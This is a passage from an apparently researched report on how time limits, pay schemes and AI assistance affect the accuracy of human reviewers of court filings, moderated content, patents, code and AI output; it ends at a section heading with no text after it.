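Debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them, file as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A court can grant a default judgment when the defendant has not responded. Court attorneys first check the papers, about 55 pages per case on average, against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) divided the attorneys' weekly hours by the weekly cases and estimated that staffing allows four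 minutes per case. In the same study, law students who applied written guidelines to the same sort of case took 14.1 minutes on average.

At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours a year, and at 14.1 minutes they take 7,050. If an attorney can spend 1,500 hours a year on this work, the court needs between four and five attorneys at the slower pace, rather than one or two. The students were newer to the work and had to record an answer for every part of every requirement, so an experienced attorney could probably do a careful check in less than 14 minutes. Timing a sample of attorneys would show how long they need.

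Worledge and colleagues also audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. Creditors made these errors, not a model, but the attorneys' job resembles a reviewer's because a wrong filing goes through unless somebody notices the fault. The audit cannot show that the court missed the errors for lack of time. The court's standard procedure also had no explicit checklist, which the students had.

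An organisation that cannot hire more reviewers must choose between a short look at every case and a full check of some. Suppose that all 1,000 cases are alike, a full check takes 4.6 minutes, and the chance of finding an error rises with time according to Lijo's search formula, with an average of two minutes to find one. Spreading the six reviewers' time evenly catches about 66% of all errors. Full checks of 470 cases catch about 42%, because the other 530 cases go out unchecked. But if a reviewer needs the first minute and a half to open the file and understand the case, the even spread catches only 28% and the full checks catch 37%. Short looks may therefore be sensible for spam but bad for a 55-page court file, which takes longer to understand. They also make the record misleading, because every case is counted as reviewed.

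### The time moderators and raters get

Content moderators often work to targets measured in seconds. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India, whose cases came from several continents. The moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). In that time a moderator has to look at the item, recall a long and often changing rulebook, and decide. Their accuracy target was at least 95%, the researchers write in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025).

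The researchers used screen-sharing to watch some of the moderators work. On one Indian platform, ending a live stream or removing a post took two steps, while reducing its visibility took four. An audio moderator there said she would never recommend reducing visibility because it took too long. She skipped items flagged for it, so content such as impersonations often stayed up until another moderator dealt with it. On some other platforms, moderators were instead more likely to remove problematic posts altogether because removal took fewer steps. Two extra steps take up a large share of a 17-second review, though they would hardly matter in a four-minute one.

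Time pressure also changed how moderators used the software's suggestions. One moderator's supervisor had told her to remove every word highlighted in yellow from a profile, and the researchers saw her do so without considering the context. Anyone who works this way catches none of the software's mistaken flags. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the tools often separate an item from the conversation around it, so a moderator who wanted to consider the context would have to spend time finding it. They recommend quick-access rulebooks, separate queues for each type of violation and the same number of steps for each enforcement action, which would save time without requiring moderators to think faster.

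Data workers in the United States report similar pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews. Some employers assign each task an average estimated time, and more than half of the surveyed workers with such estimates thought they were often too short to do the task accurately. An accurate average could also produce this result if employers enforced it as a limit. In the 100-case sample above, a limit set at the true average of 4.6 minutes would be too short for three cases in ten. The survey doesn't show whether the estimates were too low overall or were accurate averages that employers enforced on every task.

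The survey was voluntary, and its organisers wanted the results to inform policy and help workers organise, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Inadequate training may also cause some of the difficulty, since untrained raters may take longer on the same task and 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that contractors who checked answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, told Bloomberg they reviewed them at breakneck speed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* gives a more recent account from a communications expert it calls Victoria. Soon after she started rating work for a leading AI lab, the client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

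These accounts are good evidence that many reviewers have less time than they think they need, and Chatterjee and colleagues show how some respond. None of the studies compared reviewers' decisions with known correct answers or tested whether the same people caught more errors when given more time.

### What shorter reviews did to patent examination

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from patent offices, where examiners have long checked claims within an allotted time. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and decides whether the new one deserves a patent. The office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so the examiner has to grant the patent unless they can state a reason to reject it. Accepting takes less work than rejecting, as it does for a reviewer who clicks "Correct" on a model's answer.

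The patent office gives examiners on higher pay grades fewer hours per application. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 on the federal pay scale gets 45.1 hours, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the same grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these cuts to study 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by July 2012.

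Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through successive promotions and compared each one's decisions before and after. Simply comparing senior and junior examiners would mislead, because those who stay long enough to become senior may differ from those who leave. Within a technical field, supervisors generally assign applications at random, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better applications. Promotions also do not come at fixed intervals, which let the researchers separate the effect of a shorter time allowance from the effect of another year's experience.

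With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious. Obviousness rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. As an examiner's time fell by about half between grades GS-7 and GS-14, the grant rate rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7.

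Promotions near the top of the scale also bring authority to sign decisions without a colleague's review, so an examiner might grant more patents because of the missing review rather than the shorter time. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the lower promotions cut the time without changing this authority, and that bonuses and work credits follow the same rules at every grade.

A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean more errors, since hurried examiners could also be dropping unjustified objections. There is no record of the correct decision for each of the 1.4 million applications. But as examiners rose to grades that gave them less time per application, the patents they issued were renewed less often by their holders and cited less often by other patents, which suggests that the extra patents were worse than average. Both measures are indirect, because a valid patent may be worthless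 and an invalid one may be profitable. The study therefore gives firmer evidence on how time changes decisions than on how many wrong decisions result.

For reviewers of model output, the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. Examiners spend hours on a case and moderators spend seconds, so a 50% cut in time could do much more damage in one job than in the other. Hurried reviewers will probably accept more outputs wherever accepting takes less work than rejecting. Where removing a post is quickest, as on some of the platforms in India, hurried moderators will remove more posts. In a 2023 policy proposal for The Hamilton Project, Frakes and Wasserman recommend giving examiners more time, particularly at the higher grades.

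### When a shorter check is also a better one

Reviewers can spend less time on a case without losing accuracy if checking is easier. Worledge and colleagues built the Los Angeles court an assistant that uses a language model to go through the filings. For each legal requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and the supporting passages. The user can open the original page with the cited words highlighted.

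Sixty-six law students took part in a test of the assistant after 80 minutes of training. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Half of the reviews were done by students working alone and half by students using the assistant. With the assistant, students were 25.9% faster per requirement on average and judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% when working alone, a relative gain of 6.0%.

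Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Five of the seven requirements had defects in the test cases, 89 in all. The published rates imply that students alone found 67 of these (about 75%) and students with the assistant found 75 (about 84%). False alarms on the same requirements fell from roughly 128 to 70. The assistant's effect varied by type of defect. Students caught 11 of 18 inconsistencies between the complaint and the request when working alone and 17 with the assistant. For the debtor's address, they caught 13 of 19 defects alone and 12 with the assistant.

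Students with the assistant saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. For example, they saved 34% of the time and made 47% fewer errors when checking the date of the last payment. The chain of title, which records who has owned the debt, requires more reasoning once the documents are found, and the time saving there was 18%, which was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, cited by Worledge and colleagues, fits this pattern. Highlighting the relevant parts of legal complaints cut 206 law students' working time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality.

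A check can get shorter because the reviewer no longer has to find the evidence, which leaves time to read it, or because the reviewer is rushed. A rushed reviewer has the same work to do in less time and has to skip some of it. The two can look identical in a log of handling times, but a manager can tell them apart by measuring the detection rate before and after the change and looking at which steps got shorter. For example, benefits caseworkers might finish sooner because they can open the right bank statement in five seconds instead of two minutes, or because they have stopped opening bank statements.

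A citation can also make reviewers think they have seen everything relevant. The court's assistant retrieves either four or ten pages for a requirement, out of a file that averages 55. A cited page can prove that the complaint gives a certain payment date, but it can't rule out a contradiction on another page. The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but in a few cases per requirement they accepted an error that students working alone had avoided. A time allowance for assisted review should therefore include time to search beyond the cited passages, at least in a sample of cases.

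The students also had better working conditions than court staff have. Based on the published averages, they took roughly 4.3 minutes to check the seven requirements with the assistant and about 5.8 without it. Even the faster group used slightly more than the four minutes that the court's attorneys have for over a dozen requirements. If the court cut its staff by a quarter because of the tool, the attorneys would be as rushed as before and would have a recommendation on the screen that they could simply accept. The students also used the assistant for only one session, which is too short for habits of overreliance to develop. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court.

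### When output grows faster than the reviewers

AI tools can fill a review queue much faster than an organisation can add reviewers. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang describe an industry panel at which managers discussed this problem. In 15 to 30 minutes, someone with little expertise can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report that an expert then spends hours correcting. The person drafting used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but those shares have now reversed. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes have to "let it go". These are anecdotes, but software companies keep records that can be used to track the same change month by month.

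In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

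| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that humans approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew faster than their percentage because the total tripled. In early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a careful check would presumably have taken longer.

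Reviewers who approve a change without commenting may have spent an hour reading it, so these numbers do not prove that reviewers stopped checking. He and colleagues also found that AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. The available quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and engineers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after merging an AI-authored change than to open a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught enough problems to make up for the lost human attention. But the company's data would not show a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. He and colleagues conclude that quality did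 not drop suddenly but that slower damage remains possible.

The pattern is less clear outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use. The rate for those with traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few very productive people rather than from AI-written code as such.

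Many teams also have AI review code, and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that rising volume is a reason for adopting it. People still have work to do, since 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. Some also use AI to decide where to look first, and a quarter use it to prioritize changes. That ranking needs its own test, because a reviewer who never opens the low-priority changes will not notice when it is wrong.

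The court experiment gives a rough idea of how much faster checking could help. If an assistant cut the time for each review by 26%, each reviewer could handle 1.35 times as many cases with the same care. The company also had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before, so together they could have covered about twice the original volume. The actual volume was 3.1 times the original, so about a third of the changes would still have had no careful human check, even if code review had sped up as much as court review and the changes had not grown longer.

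A company in this position can slow new work to what its reviewers can handle, or it can let some of the work through without human review. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target. The time per case stays at the figure from the careful sample, so a manager who wants to triple output has to find the extra reviewing hours first.

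## Paying for correct decisions: what the experiments found

Researchers have tested several versions of an accuracy bonus, which is extra pay for decisions that match a known correct answer, on people who check AI output. Most made little or no difference to accuracy, even where they changed how people worked.

### Flat fees and older studies of online work

A worker on a flat fee gets the same amount for a batch of cases however many of the decisions are right. Higher flat fees do not consistently improve labels, according to Beck and colleagues, who cite studies by Auer and colleagues (2021) and Ye and colleagues (2017).

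Older experiments that tied pay to performance had mixed results. According to Holstein and colleagues' summary, Stone and Ziebart (1995) found that people paid for performance took longer to decide, looked at more information and chose more accurately than people rewarded at random. In studies of online piecework, Ho and colleagues (2015) found that performance pay helped where extra effort makes a difference. Beck and colleagues list Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) and Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) as finding no benefit, though Shaw and colleagues did get more accurate judgments when they combined payment with a prompt to consider how other workers would answer.

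### A prize for the most accurate tenth

The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and paid each £1.95 to check ten tables. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They told a random half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive another £0.75. Scores came from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

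The offer had no meaningful effect. People who saw it rejected slightly more suggestions, including correct ones, and were no more accurate. It also had no significant effect on accuracy, detection or false alarms in a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

The prize was worth little to a typical participant. One in ten won it, so it averaged 7.5p per person, or about 4% of the fee, for roughly nine minutes of checking. Anyone who expected to finish in the middle of the ranking had almost no reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may already have been doing their best, since some wrote to say the work interested them and many spent longer on each screen than expected.

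The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the researchers had changed a digit or made a similar slip, and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the definitions. Another suggestion, for the company BlackBerry, was correct, but participants needed to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why. Only 21% judged it correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the others had probably misunderstood the rules, and offering a prize cannot correct a misunderstanding.

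The same experiment varied the effort of rejecting a suggestion. Some participants had to enter the right value after clicking "Incorrect", while others only had to click. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions, missed more of the wrong ones and raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). The statistical model also showed the drop in rejections and false alarms, but no difference in accuracy.

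Slightly higher accuracy here would not show that the extra typing is worthwhile, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, far more than in most real queues. In a queue with few errors, a manager who watched only overall accuracy might welcome the extra typing even as more errors escaped. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that accepting and rejecting take the judge the same effort.

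Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than the bonus did. About 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about these attitudes a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. Still, an employer who recruits reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI may get people who miss more of its errors.

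### An extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a much larger bonus to every rater who met a set standard. The raters, also from Prolific, earned an hourly wage for judging whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Specially trained raters had already determined the correct answers. Anyone who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right received a bonus equal to the hourly rate.

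Some raters did their own research without help. Others also saw an AI fact-checker's work, either just its search results and selected quotations or those plus its reasoning and verdict. The bonus results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right about 60% of the time.

Unassisted raters were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters who saw only search results and quotations were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict also did slightly worse with the bonus, though again the difference was not significant. The bonus slowed raters by about the same amount in each condition, so they apparently took more care but were not measurably more accurate. Showing raters the search results and quotations had a larger effect than the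 bonus, raising accuracy by six points among raters who were not offered it.

The bonus did appear to help in one comparison. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it (p = .049). These raters never saw the fact-checker's verdict, so the result is not evidence that money helps people resist a wrong suggestion. Jain and colleagues interpret it as an improvement on harder sentences. The published averages imply that accuracy on the other sentences was about a point lower with the bonus. The result comes from one of eight significance tests in that part of the paper. If the bonus had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below .05 would be about one in three.

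There was no sign that the bonus reduced overreliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong and neither group had a bonus, these raters' odds of judging the sentence correctly were a little under half those of unassisted raters. When both groups had the bonus, the odds were about a third of those of unassisted raters. The groups with both assistance and a bonus started a week later than the others, so this comparison is less reliable.

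Jain and colleagues had reason to expect an effect. They cite Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* found that a larger monetary incentive reduced overreliance on AI. That fits the acceptance rule, under which higher stakes make independent work more worthwhile. In the fact-checking task, however, raters may have spent their extra time reading a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict. If so, higher stakes would do little unless raters also looked for their own evidence.

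Another weakness of the 80% threshold was that it rewarded luck as well as skill. Raters in these experiments judged about 14 sentences an hour. Over 14 sentences, a rater who is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of reaching the threshold, and one who is right 80% of the time has only a 45% chance. Over six sentences, the minimum for the bonus, the weaker rater's chance rises to 42%, so they would do best to stop there. A threshold applied over several hundred cases would separate the two raters much more reliably.

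### Fifteen dollars for each right answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that paid people to answer difficult questions with AI help. The first had 192 participants, who each received £18.16 for a session with four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on three of the four. Half the participants knew they could earn another £6.

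To earn the £6 bonus, a participant had to question GPT-3.5 so well that, by imitating their approach, the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 other questions. Nobody earned it, though one participant came within about a tenth of a point. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. While they worked, participants couldn't tell whether more questioning was getting them closer to earning it.

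The second study was closer to a job. It involved 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions over several weeks and did about 20 minutes of online research on each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, and these answers were right 75% of the time. The first 67 freelancers received $17.50 per question. The other 39 received the same fee plus a $15 bonus for each correct answer on 45 of the questions, up to $675 in bonuses.

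The first group was 72% to 74% accurate and the second 74% to 75%, depending on whether the freelancers also saw research tips written by the AI. Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions along with the pay and did not assign people to the two pay schemes at random, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bonus. But even with $15 at stake on each answer, the freelancers were about as accurate as the AI whose answers they were researching.

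A freelancer who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time and earned an average bonus of $11.25 per question. Raising accuracy to 85% through research would have increased the average bonus to $12.75, a gain of only $1.50 for 20 minutes' work. Most of the bonus therefore paid for GPT-4's accuracy.

### A bonus for solving the case independently

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people for their own contribution instead. They gave each of 180 participants five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, the first screen showed the AI's answer and confidence level. Participants could accept that answer or choose to solve the image themselves on a second screen, which showed the 16 categories without the AI's answer.

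Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all with a maximum of £1.80 on top of a £1 fee:

| Scheme | Any correct final answer | Extra for choosing to solve and being right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Uniform bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on images where the AI's confidence was below 50%, nothing on the rest |

The images fell into three equal groups: those on which earlier human labellers had done better than the AI, those on which the AI had done better, and those on which they had done about equally well.

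| Result | Standard | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| AI's answer accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI's answer accepted where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| AI's answer accepted where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
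| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people choose to solve far more images, but only the targeted bonus raised accuracy where people do better than the AI. Under the uniform bonus, many participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer, which they had just seen. Some of them must have solved the image honestly, since people who do will often agree with a correct AI. But several participants admitted to copying the answer for the money. One wrote that even with a correct recommendation, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus."

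The payoffs explain why. The researchers set the confidence levels so that the AI was right about 87.5% of the time when its confidence was "very high". Under the uniform bonus, accepting such an answer earned 2.6p on average, while choosing to solve the image and then copying the AI's answer earned 5.25p. The targeted scheme removed this opportunity by paying no bonus on high-confidence images. It did pay a bonus when confidence was "low". The AI was right about 37.5% of the time on those images, so copying its answer earned 3.4p on average, while someone who could solve them with 60% accuracy would average 5.4p by doing so.

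The uniform bonus was also more generous than the researchers intended. They set it so that accepting everything and solving everything would each earn about 45p, assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds. Participants under this scheme chose to solve most images but still completed almost 27 in five minutes, or about 11 seconds each. Someone who chose to solve 27 images and got 63% right would have earned about £1.02. An employer who overestimates how long a task takes could overpay in the same way, on a larger scale.

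The evidence that accuracy improved is weaker than the paper's p-values suggest. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The gain was larger where people do better than the AI, about 7.5 points, but that was still only a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither gain would be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The paper's tests gave more weight to participants whose results were estimated more precisely, which made small differences look very certain.

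The evidence for a change in behaviour is much stronger, though the weighting affects its size too. People who never accepted the AI's answer counted more heavily in the overall average. A simple average of the three groups of images gives acceptance rates of about 48% under the standard scheme, 21% under the uniform scheme and 33% under the targeted scheme. The drop is smaller than in the table but still large.

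The targeted bonus also had drawbacks. Participants reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. They also shifted their effort away from images without a bonus, accepting the AI's answer on 45.2% of them, compared with only 10.1% of images with a bonus. This is sensible as long as the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but the scheme gives reviewers no extra reason to look for serious mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

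### When a bonus can help

Ho and colleagues' result suggests offering a bonus only where more effort would reveal the error. A benefits caseworker who thinks one-off payments count as income will sign an incorrect letter even after reading the bank statements. Before offering a bonus, a manager could pay a few reviewers by the hour to recheck a sample containing known errors, with no time limit. If they catch hardly any more errors than usual, the money is probably better spent on training or improving the evidence reviewers have.

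Reviewers also need to see how their own work leads to the bonus. A prize for the top 10% gives most people little reason to change, and a fixed threshold gives none to someone far below it or safely above it. Paying for each error caught avoids both problems, but the employer has to know which outputs were wrong and account for false alarms, or reviewers will reject too many correct outputs.

Reviewers also need permission to slow down. Jain and colleagues' raters took longer when they could earn a bonus, and Holstein and colleagues' participants completed fewer images under the targeted scheme. A reviewer with a quota of 120 cases an hour cannot slow down like this. If the employer also pays a productivity bonus, reviewers may lose it by taking the time to earn the bonus for correct decisions.

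### What short tasks leave out

Most of these experiments lasted between five minutes and a few hours, and errors were far more common than in a typical review queue. Beck and colleagues' participants saw four wrong suggestions in about the last six minutes of the task. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case and checks a model that is wrong 5% of the time would see about one error every 80 minutes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether a bonus keeps people alert through a long run of correct outputs.

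Reviewers also learn. Between two rounds of the fact-checking experiments, unassisted raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, a gain about four times the difference between unassisted raters with and without a bonus. Practice may not explain the whole gain, because raters chose whether to return. The more experienced raters no longer benefited from seeing search results and quotations, and the version that showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A pay scheme tested on beginners could likewise have a different effect once they have six months of experience.

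Employees would also have more time to learn how to exploit a bonus. Some of Holstein and colleagues' participants discovered within five minutes that they could copy the AI's answer and still collect the extra money. Over a year, reviewers could work out which cases the auditors tend to check and tell their colleagues. But a bonus that is a significant part of someone's income might motivate them more than 75p does.

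Even the flat-fee groups in these experiments had a reason to be careful. Recchia and colleagues admitted only people with a Prolific approval rate of at least 97% to their first study, so a participant who did careless work risked losing access to future studies. Employees have different reasons, such as promotion, job security and the opinion of their colleagues, and a bonus may strengthen or weaken these. Only the freelancers' study followed the same people through weeks of paid checking, but its bonus was not assigned at random.

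## How moderators and data labellers are paid in practice

A reviewer's pay usually depends on a contract the reviewer never sees, between the outsourcer and its client. The contract may set a price per case, per hour or per full-time position. It may also set targets for speed or accuracy, called service levels, and an outsourcer that misses them can lose part of its fee.

### From the client's invoice to the reviewer's wage

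In a 2021 article reprinted by the NZ Herald, Adam Satariano and Mike Isaac of the New York Times described Facebook's payments to the consulting firm Accenture, then its largest moderation contractor. Accenture billed for roughly 1,900 full-time moderators in Manila and 1,300 in Mumbai, among other places, and its monthly invoices listed the hours worked and the volume of content reviewed. It received $50 or more an hour for each moderator in the United States, where starting pay in some cities was $18 an hour.

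A moderator in Austin told the reporters that he reviewed 500 to 700 posts a shift. At $50 an hour, an eight-hour shift costs the client $400, or about 67 cents per post if the moderator reviews 600. A moderator paid $18 an hour receives 24 cents of that. The other 43 cents cover benefits, managers, counsellors, offices and Accenture's profit.

When the client pays by the hour, the outsourcer earns nothing extra from a faster moderator, but the client's cost per post halves if the moderator works twice as fast. A client whose invoice shows both hours and volume can track that cost every month. When the client pays per post, the outsourcer gains from speed instead. Suppose it receives 67 cents a post and spends $30 an hour on each moderator, including overheads. It keeps about $20 an hour if the moderator reviews 75 posts and $37 at 100 posts, but only breaks even at 45 posts, or 80 seconds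 each. An outsourcer paid this way has a strong reason to set a quota even if it pays its moderators by the hour. Anyone buying careful review therefore has to check what the outsourcer earns from a slow case as well as what the reviewer earns.

Contracts of this kind rarely become public with their prices. In 2021 the BBC advertised for a single supplier to moderate comments on its own sites and social media pages for up to 24 hours a day. It estimated the contract's value at £2.9 million before tax and put the criteria for choosing a supplier in separate procurement documents. The amount of work would depend on the BBC's "flexible daily moderation requirements". When demand varies like this, either the supplier pays idle staff on quiet days or the moderators lose pay because they work only when comments arrive.

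A *Master Services Agreement for Contact Center Services*, which a company filed with the US securities regulator, covers call-centre work rather than moderation, but it suggests how such contracts are structured. Its attachments include headcount requirements, volume forecasts, service levels and a method for calculating fees. The company removed some information from the public copy because it expected disclosure to harm it competitively. In data labelling, Appen's general terms (2022) have each customer order work through a separate "statement of work" that specifies the services. Two labellers at the same outsourcer may therefore work to quite different requirements.

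A service level can give an outsourcer a reason to hurry even when it bills by the hour. Suppose a client pays $100,000 a month and deducts 5% if too many cases wait longer than 24 hours. A slow month then costs the outsourcer $5,000, but rushing through the backlog on the last day costs it nothing unless the contract also penalises missed errors and somebody measures them. Such deadlines can also originate outside the contract. In 2007 Facebook agreed with New York's attorney general to take down pornographic posts within 24 hours of a user flagging them, and the volume soon overwhelmed the employees doing the work.

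Outsourcing firms often have little power to object to a client's terms. When Satariano and Isaac wrote, Facebook accounted for a third of the business of another contractor, TaskUs. Accenture's chief executive ordered a review of the moderation work in 2019, but the firm kept the Facebook contracts. People involved said it did so because the client was too valuable to lose. Newsday reported that in April 2026 the Kenyan contractor Sama issued layoff notices affecting 1,108 people after Meta ended a "major engagement" at its Nairobi office. By then Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta and was doing work such as data labelling.

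Clients can also change the job itself. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement with moderators over the psychological harm of the work. Less than a month later, according to The Intercept (2020), Accenture told its teams that it had renegotiated its contract and that hundreds of moderators would have to look at more extreme content. Facebook's rules also changed often. Moderators who deleted posts using a petrol pump emoji as slang for selling marijuana learned that they should leave such posts up, and later that they should delete them. Accenture employees said they could lose their jobs if they made mistakes more than 5% of the time, so a rule change that the client explained badly could count against them.

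### Moderators whose bonus is half their pay

UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* (2025) draws on a survey of 206 moderators worldwide and interviews with more than forty workers in six countries. Many interviewees said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that the only way to keep up was to watch at double or triple speed. At one site, moderators had to follow two streams of content at once.

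UNI, an international federation of trade unions, is trying to organise moderators, and its recommendations include collective bargaining. Its report gives no sampling method for the survey and prints no replies from the companies. The bonus figure comes from the interviews, and elsewhere UNI more cautiously cites "examples" in which half of pay depended on speed and output. The report is therefore good evidence that such schemes exist, but not of how common they are. When the New York Times asked Facebook and Accenture about moderation in 2021, Facebook's spokesperson said the company worked with its partners on how best to support the teams, and Accenture's said the work was essential to keeping the internet safe. Neither quoted statement addressed the speed of the work or its effect on pay.

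A large bonus for reaching a target can put more pressure on a moderator than a piece rate does. Suppose a moderator gets $20 a day plus $20 for completing 500 items. A moderator who completes 500 earns an average of 8 cents an item. But one who has done 490 with a few minutes left stands to earn $2 for each of the last ten, and a careful look at any of them could cost the whole $20. The pressure to hurry is greatest just before the target and ends after item 500, when there is no more money to gain. A moderator who knows by noon that the target is out of reach can also slow down without losing any pay.

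Speeding up a video also makes some errors harder to catch. At triple speed, a weapon that appears for three seconds is on screen for one, and speech can become hard to follow. If a model flags a video for one sentence, the moderator needs to hear that sentence in context to judge whether the flag is right.

Quality also affects the bonus in some of these jobs. A moderator in Colombia told UNI Global Union that managers demanded more speed, punished workers for missing a quality standard that changed every month, and "always take away our bonuses". Tying bonuses to quality might encourage careful work if the standard were stable and covered the right errors, but a moderator who expects to lose the bonus anyway has little reason to try to meet the standard.

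The same pay rules discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. Some platforms let them blur disturbing images, but having to remove the blur to label details precisely slowed them down, and many rarely used the feature. Two interviewees could switch off the most disturbing content. When they did, they often received few or no tasks, and the system treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time.

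### What an hour of labelling pays

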